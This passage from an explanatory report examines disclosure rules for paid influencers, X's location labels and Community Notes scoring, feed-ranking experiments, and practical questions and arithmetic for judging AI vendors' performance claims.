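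The rules for paid political posts are even weaker. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign money, does not require influencers to say that a campaign has paid them. It considered the matter in 2023 but left it out of its new rules, according to Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023). In the *Statement of Commissioners Ellen L. Weintraub and Shana M. Broussard*, two of its members objected that the public may not realise it is watching paid messages. The Campaign Legal Center, an election law group, petitioned the FEC in October 2025 to require "paid for by" labels.

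By August 2026 only California and Texas required disclosure of paid political posts, according to *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters* (Austin, 2026). Texas requires it when someone earns more than $100 for a post, The Texas Tribune reports. California's watchdog has to ask a court to order disclosure, which can take months, so a state legislator proposed letting it impose fines of up to $5,000 directly. Some campaigns have asked creators to hide the payment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

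These rules were written for elections and would miss much of the paid talk about AI. For example, Build American AI paid a mother on Instagram to say that American AI was good for jobs, which isn't a request to vote for anyone. A federal bill from Rep. Takano's office (2026) would require political committees to tell influencers about their duty to disclose, but a non-profit like Build American AI may not count as a committee. Transformer could work out what the group spent on recruiting supporters only because Google and Meta publish advertising data. FEC records show that $500,000 of the group's money came from Leading the Future.

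A label may not make a message much less persuasive. Shaka Smith, an influencer in Los Angeles, opened a paid video for a candidate for governor by saying "This is an ad". He told Austin that he thought the video still had an effect, because his followers trust him. He has a financial interest in thinking so, but his view fits the experiment in which labels on AI-written messages made no difference. Disclosure at least lets viewers, journalists and rivals find out who is paying.

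The European Union (EU) goes further with its regulation on political advertising, which since October 2025 has required labels that name the sponsor. The regulation covers messages meant to influence legislation as well as elections, so it would apply to a paid campaign about an AI law. Google and Meta responded by refusing all political adverts in the EU, which leaves unlabelled influencer posts as a tempting alternative. EU consumer law also bans fake reviews.

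The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks from their services, including manipulation by fake accounts, to keep a public archive of adverts, and to give approved researchers access to data. These duties don't include checking whether an advert for a chatbot is true. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failings in its advertising archive and for obstructing researchers.

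### Labels that say where an account is

In November 2025, X began to show on user profiles the country or region where each account seems to operate. This addresses sock puppets, such as an account run by a foreign contractor posing as a worried American. Darren Linvill of Clemson told Huo (2025) he had long suspected that some supposedly British accounts posting about Scottish independence were Iranian. The new label showed that one of them was connected through an Iranian app store.

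*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,200 politically minded accounts that claimed to be American. X's location labels placed half of them in the United States and half abroad. The researchers compared how much each half's posting changed over the same weeks, to separate the effect of the labels from events that affected everybody. Accounts labelled as abroad posted 13.1% less after the labels appeared. The fall was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, but close to zero for those in Europe, where more of the accounts may belong to Americans who have moved.

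The average post from an account whose location label did not match the location it claimed drew as many reposts and replies as before the labels were introduced, probably because the label appears on the profile page and not beside the post. These accounts were no more partisan than others, but they posted more about cryptocurrency and more scams, so the labels may do more against fraud than against propaganda. The study tracked existing accounts, so it would have missed an operator who abandoned one and opened another.

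X's location labels can be wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that one placed the American video-maker Hank Green in Japan. Users can also evade them with software that disguises their location, as most of the fake accounts that defended Nvidia apparently did. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) also warns that governments could use the labels to pursue critics abroad. Deleting fake accounts avoids that risk, but NATO's researchers found that platforms often leave their fake likes in place.

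### Notes that opponents agree on

Community Notes, also on X, tackles false claims by real people. Volunteers write a correction to a post, other volunteers rate it, and X shows it to everyone if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. At first X published notes that enough raters liked, as *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) explains, which let a majority decide. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the newer method, which predicts the rating that person u will give note n:

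predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is and i_n is how helpful the note is. The f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software infers from past ratings. If only one camp likes a note, the shared viewpoint term, f_u × f_n, accounts for their approval and i_n stays low. X publishes a note if i_n reaches 0.40, f_n is close to the middle and the note passes some further checks.

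The software also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. If r is the average approval left after accounting for the other terms, a note with k ratings scores about r × k/(k + 9). A note with an r of 0.8 needs nine ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an r of 0.6 needs 18. Many notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte found 178,783 notes that would pass if similar ratings kept arriving, and nearly half of the older ones received no ratings after their first day.

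X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta, which has adopted a version of the system, publishes 6%. Laprevotte cites studies in which published notes cut reshares by 45% to 62%, but by the time a note appears, a post has often had about 80% of its engagement. If a note halves the remaining 20%, the post loses only a tenth of its total. Laprevotte's improved rule would publish many more notes, but in a replay of old data it was less than an hour faster for the notes that X also published.

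Correcting misleading posts doesn't seem to make people's later posts less misleading. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a community fact-checking note corrected one of the account's posts (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*). On average, the accounts posted as much afterwards as before, and their posts were no less misleading. The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading beforehand posted 10.2% more.

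A note would have worked well on Kevin Weil's claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, since anyone could check it with Bloom. A note can do little about Sam Altman's six-word hint, because he asserted almost nothing in it. The system also guards against one main division among raters. If that division is between left and right, AI enthusiasts from both parties could approve a note about AI that sceptics from both parties think is wrong.

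Platforms could apply the same idea to their feeds. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 Americans installed a browser extension that changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. One of the five new rankings replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, another promoted thoughtful posts and demoted insulting ones, and a third added news from reliable outlets.

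Together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Individually, only the second and third described had a clear effect. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a calmer feed need not ruin a platform's business. The added news did not measurably improve people's knowledge of current affairs, so a better feed may not teach them what AI can do either. The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

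### Better measurement

Independent tests limit sellers' freedom to choose which results to show. LMArena ranked one version of Meta's Llama model second, but ranked the version Meta released 32nd. Testers aren't always as independent as they look, though. In January 2025, Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a test on which OpenAI had just announced a record score. Tests also become outdated quickly, and even a fair score on one task may be no guide to performance on another.

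Researchers can make it harder to report only the results they like by registering a trial, which means publishing in advance what they will measure and how. Stray's team registered ten outcomes, and three of them changed. Without the register, the team could have reported only those three. Even if a treatment does nothing, at least one of ten independent outcomes will look significant by luck about 40% of the time, if each has a 5% chance of doing so. Registration can't ensure that a trial has the right participants, though. METR's second experiment lost programmers who didn't want to work without AI, and a plan written in advance would not have prevented that.

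Companies could also publish failure rates. An AI that fails one time in ten has about a 4% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row, and one that fails one time in twenty has about a 21% chance. So 30 flawless demonstrations, even if honestly chosen, are good evidence against a 10% failure rate but poor evidence against a 5% one. For a firm that handles thousands of customers a month, the difference between a 5% and a 1% failure rate is large.

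Predictions are easier to check if they state a probability and a date and someone keeps score. One common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it occurs and 0.81 if it does not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so a pundit whose average is higher than that would have done better to say 50% every time. Few executives make forecasts precise enough to score, and Todd could judge them only because some had named a number. People also tend to forecast what is easy to score, usually test results rather than whether a firm gained anything.

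### Six questions for an advert

Imagine an advert that reads "Our AI agent cuts support costs by 70%". A buyer can put six questions to the company behind it.

| Question | An answer that raises confidence | An answer that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Who says it, and who pays them? | Customers who paid full price and whom the buyer can telephone | A customer who got a discount for the quote |
| Which model, and when? | The version on sale, measured last month | "Our latest AI", or a model the company has since replaced |
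| Which task? | Every request that reached firms like the buyer's | Password resets only |
| Compared with what? | The same firms' cost for each solved problem, with requests sent to AI or staff at random | An expensive call centre that the buyer would never use |
| Out of how many attempts? | The average for all 200 customers, with the worst results | "Up to 70%", or the best customer of the 200 |
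| Who checked? | An outside auditor who saw the records | Nobody |

A seller's financial interest in a claim is a reason to ask for records, but it doesn't make the claim false. An old test result can make an AI system look better or worse than it is now. A money-back guarantee is not enough to make a claim trustworthy, since Air AI offered one and the FTC has accused the company of failing to honor it.

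The third and fourth questions are probably the most useful, because a claim like "cuts support costs" can be based on several different calculations. Suppose a firm gets 10,000 requests a month and its staff spend $6 on each, or $60,000 in all. The AI costs $1 a request and closes 70% of them, and staff deal with the other 3,000. The firm now spends $10,000 on the AI and $18,000 on staff, which is a saving of 53%. An advert that says the AI "cuts costs by 70%" would be giving the share of requests closed as if it were the saving.

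Now suppose that a quarter of the 7,000 closed requests were closed only because the customer gave up on the chatbot, and those customers come back. Staff then have to deal with 1,750 annoyed people at $9 each, and the saving falls to 27%. It would be lower still if the AI had taken the easy requests and left staff with hard ones that cost more than $6 each. A 27% saving would still be well worth having, and a buyer who dismissed the advert as hype would miss it.

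As Morris points out, a buyer might even accept slightly worse answers at a much lower price. To know how much worse the answers are, the buyer should also count how many requests come back after its own staff have closed them.

If the seller can't answer, a buyer with enough customers can run a trial. She could decide beforehand to measure the cost per problem that stays solved for two weeks, then randomly assign each request to the AI or to staff for a month. The trial will try some customers' patience. A bookkeeper with six clients has too few for a trial and is better off timing her own work.

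### Can people learn to judge AI claims?

Morris hopes that her scheme of valence, effectiveness and trajectory will help the public vet opinions about AI, but she doesn't test whether people who learn it judge those opinions better. The six questions above are also unproven. Each targets a mistake that people have made, but readers might not remember the questions or apply them to a claim they like.

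Training may also make people doubt true claims along with false ones. Suppose Ben reads ten claims about AI, five true and five false, and believes four of the true ones and three of the false. After a course on hype, he believes two of the true ones and one of the false. He now rejects four false claims instead of two, which looks like progress, but he also rejects three true claims instead of one, so he is still right about six of the ten.

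In 2023 the psychologists Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five studies of two online games that teach players to spot misinformation. The games seem to have made players more likely to call both true and false stories false, but no better at telling them apart.

It may be easier to teach people to judge claims about AI, because many of these claims depend on a number that someone can ask about. A good test would show people a mixture of accurate and exaggerated claims, teach a random half of them which questions to ask, and see whether that half got better at telling the two apart. Some of the accurate claims should be startling, because a reader trained only on Nate and Air AI would probably have dismissed the news that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis.
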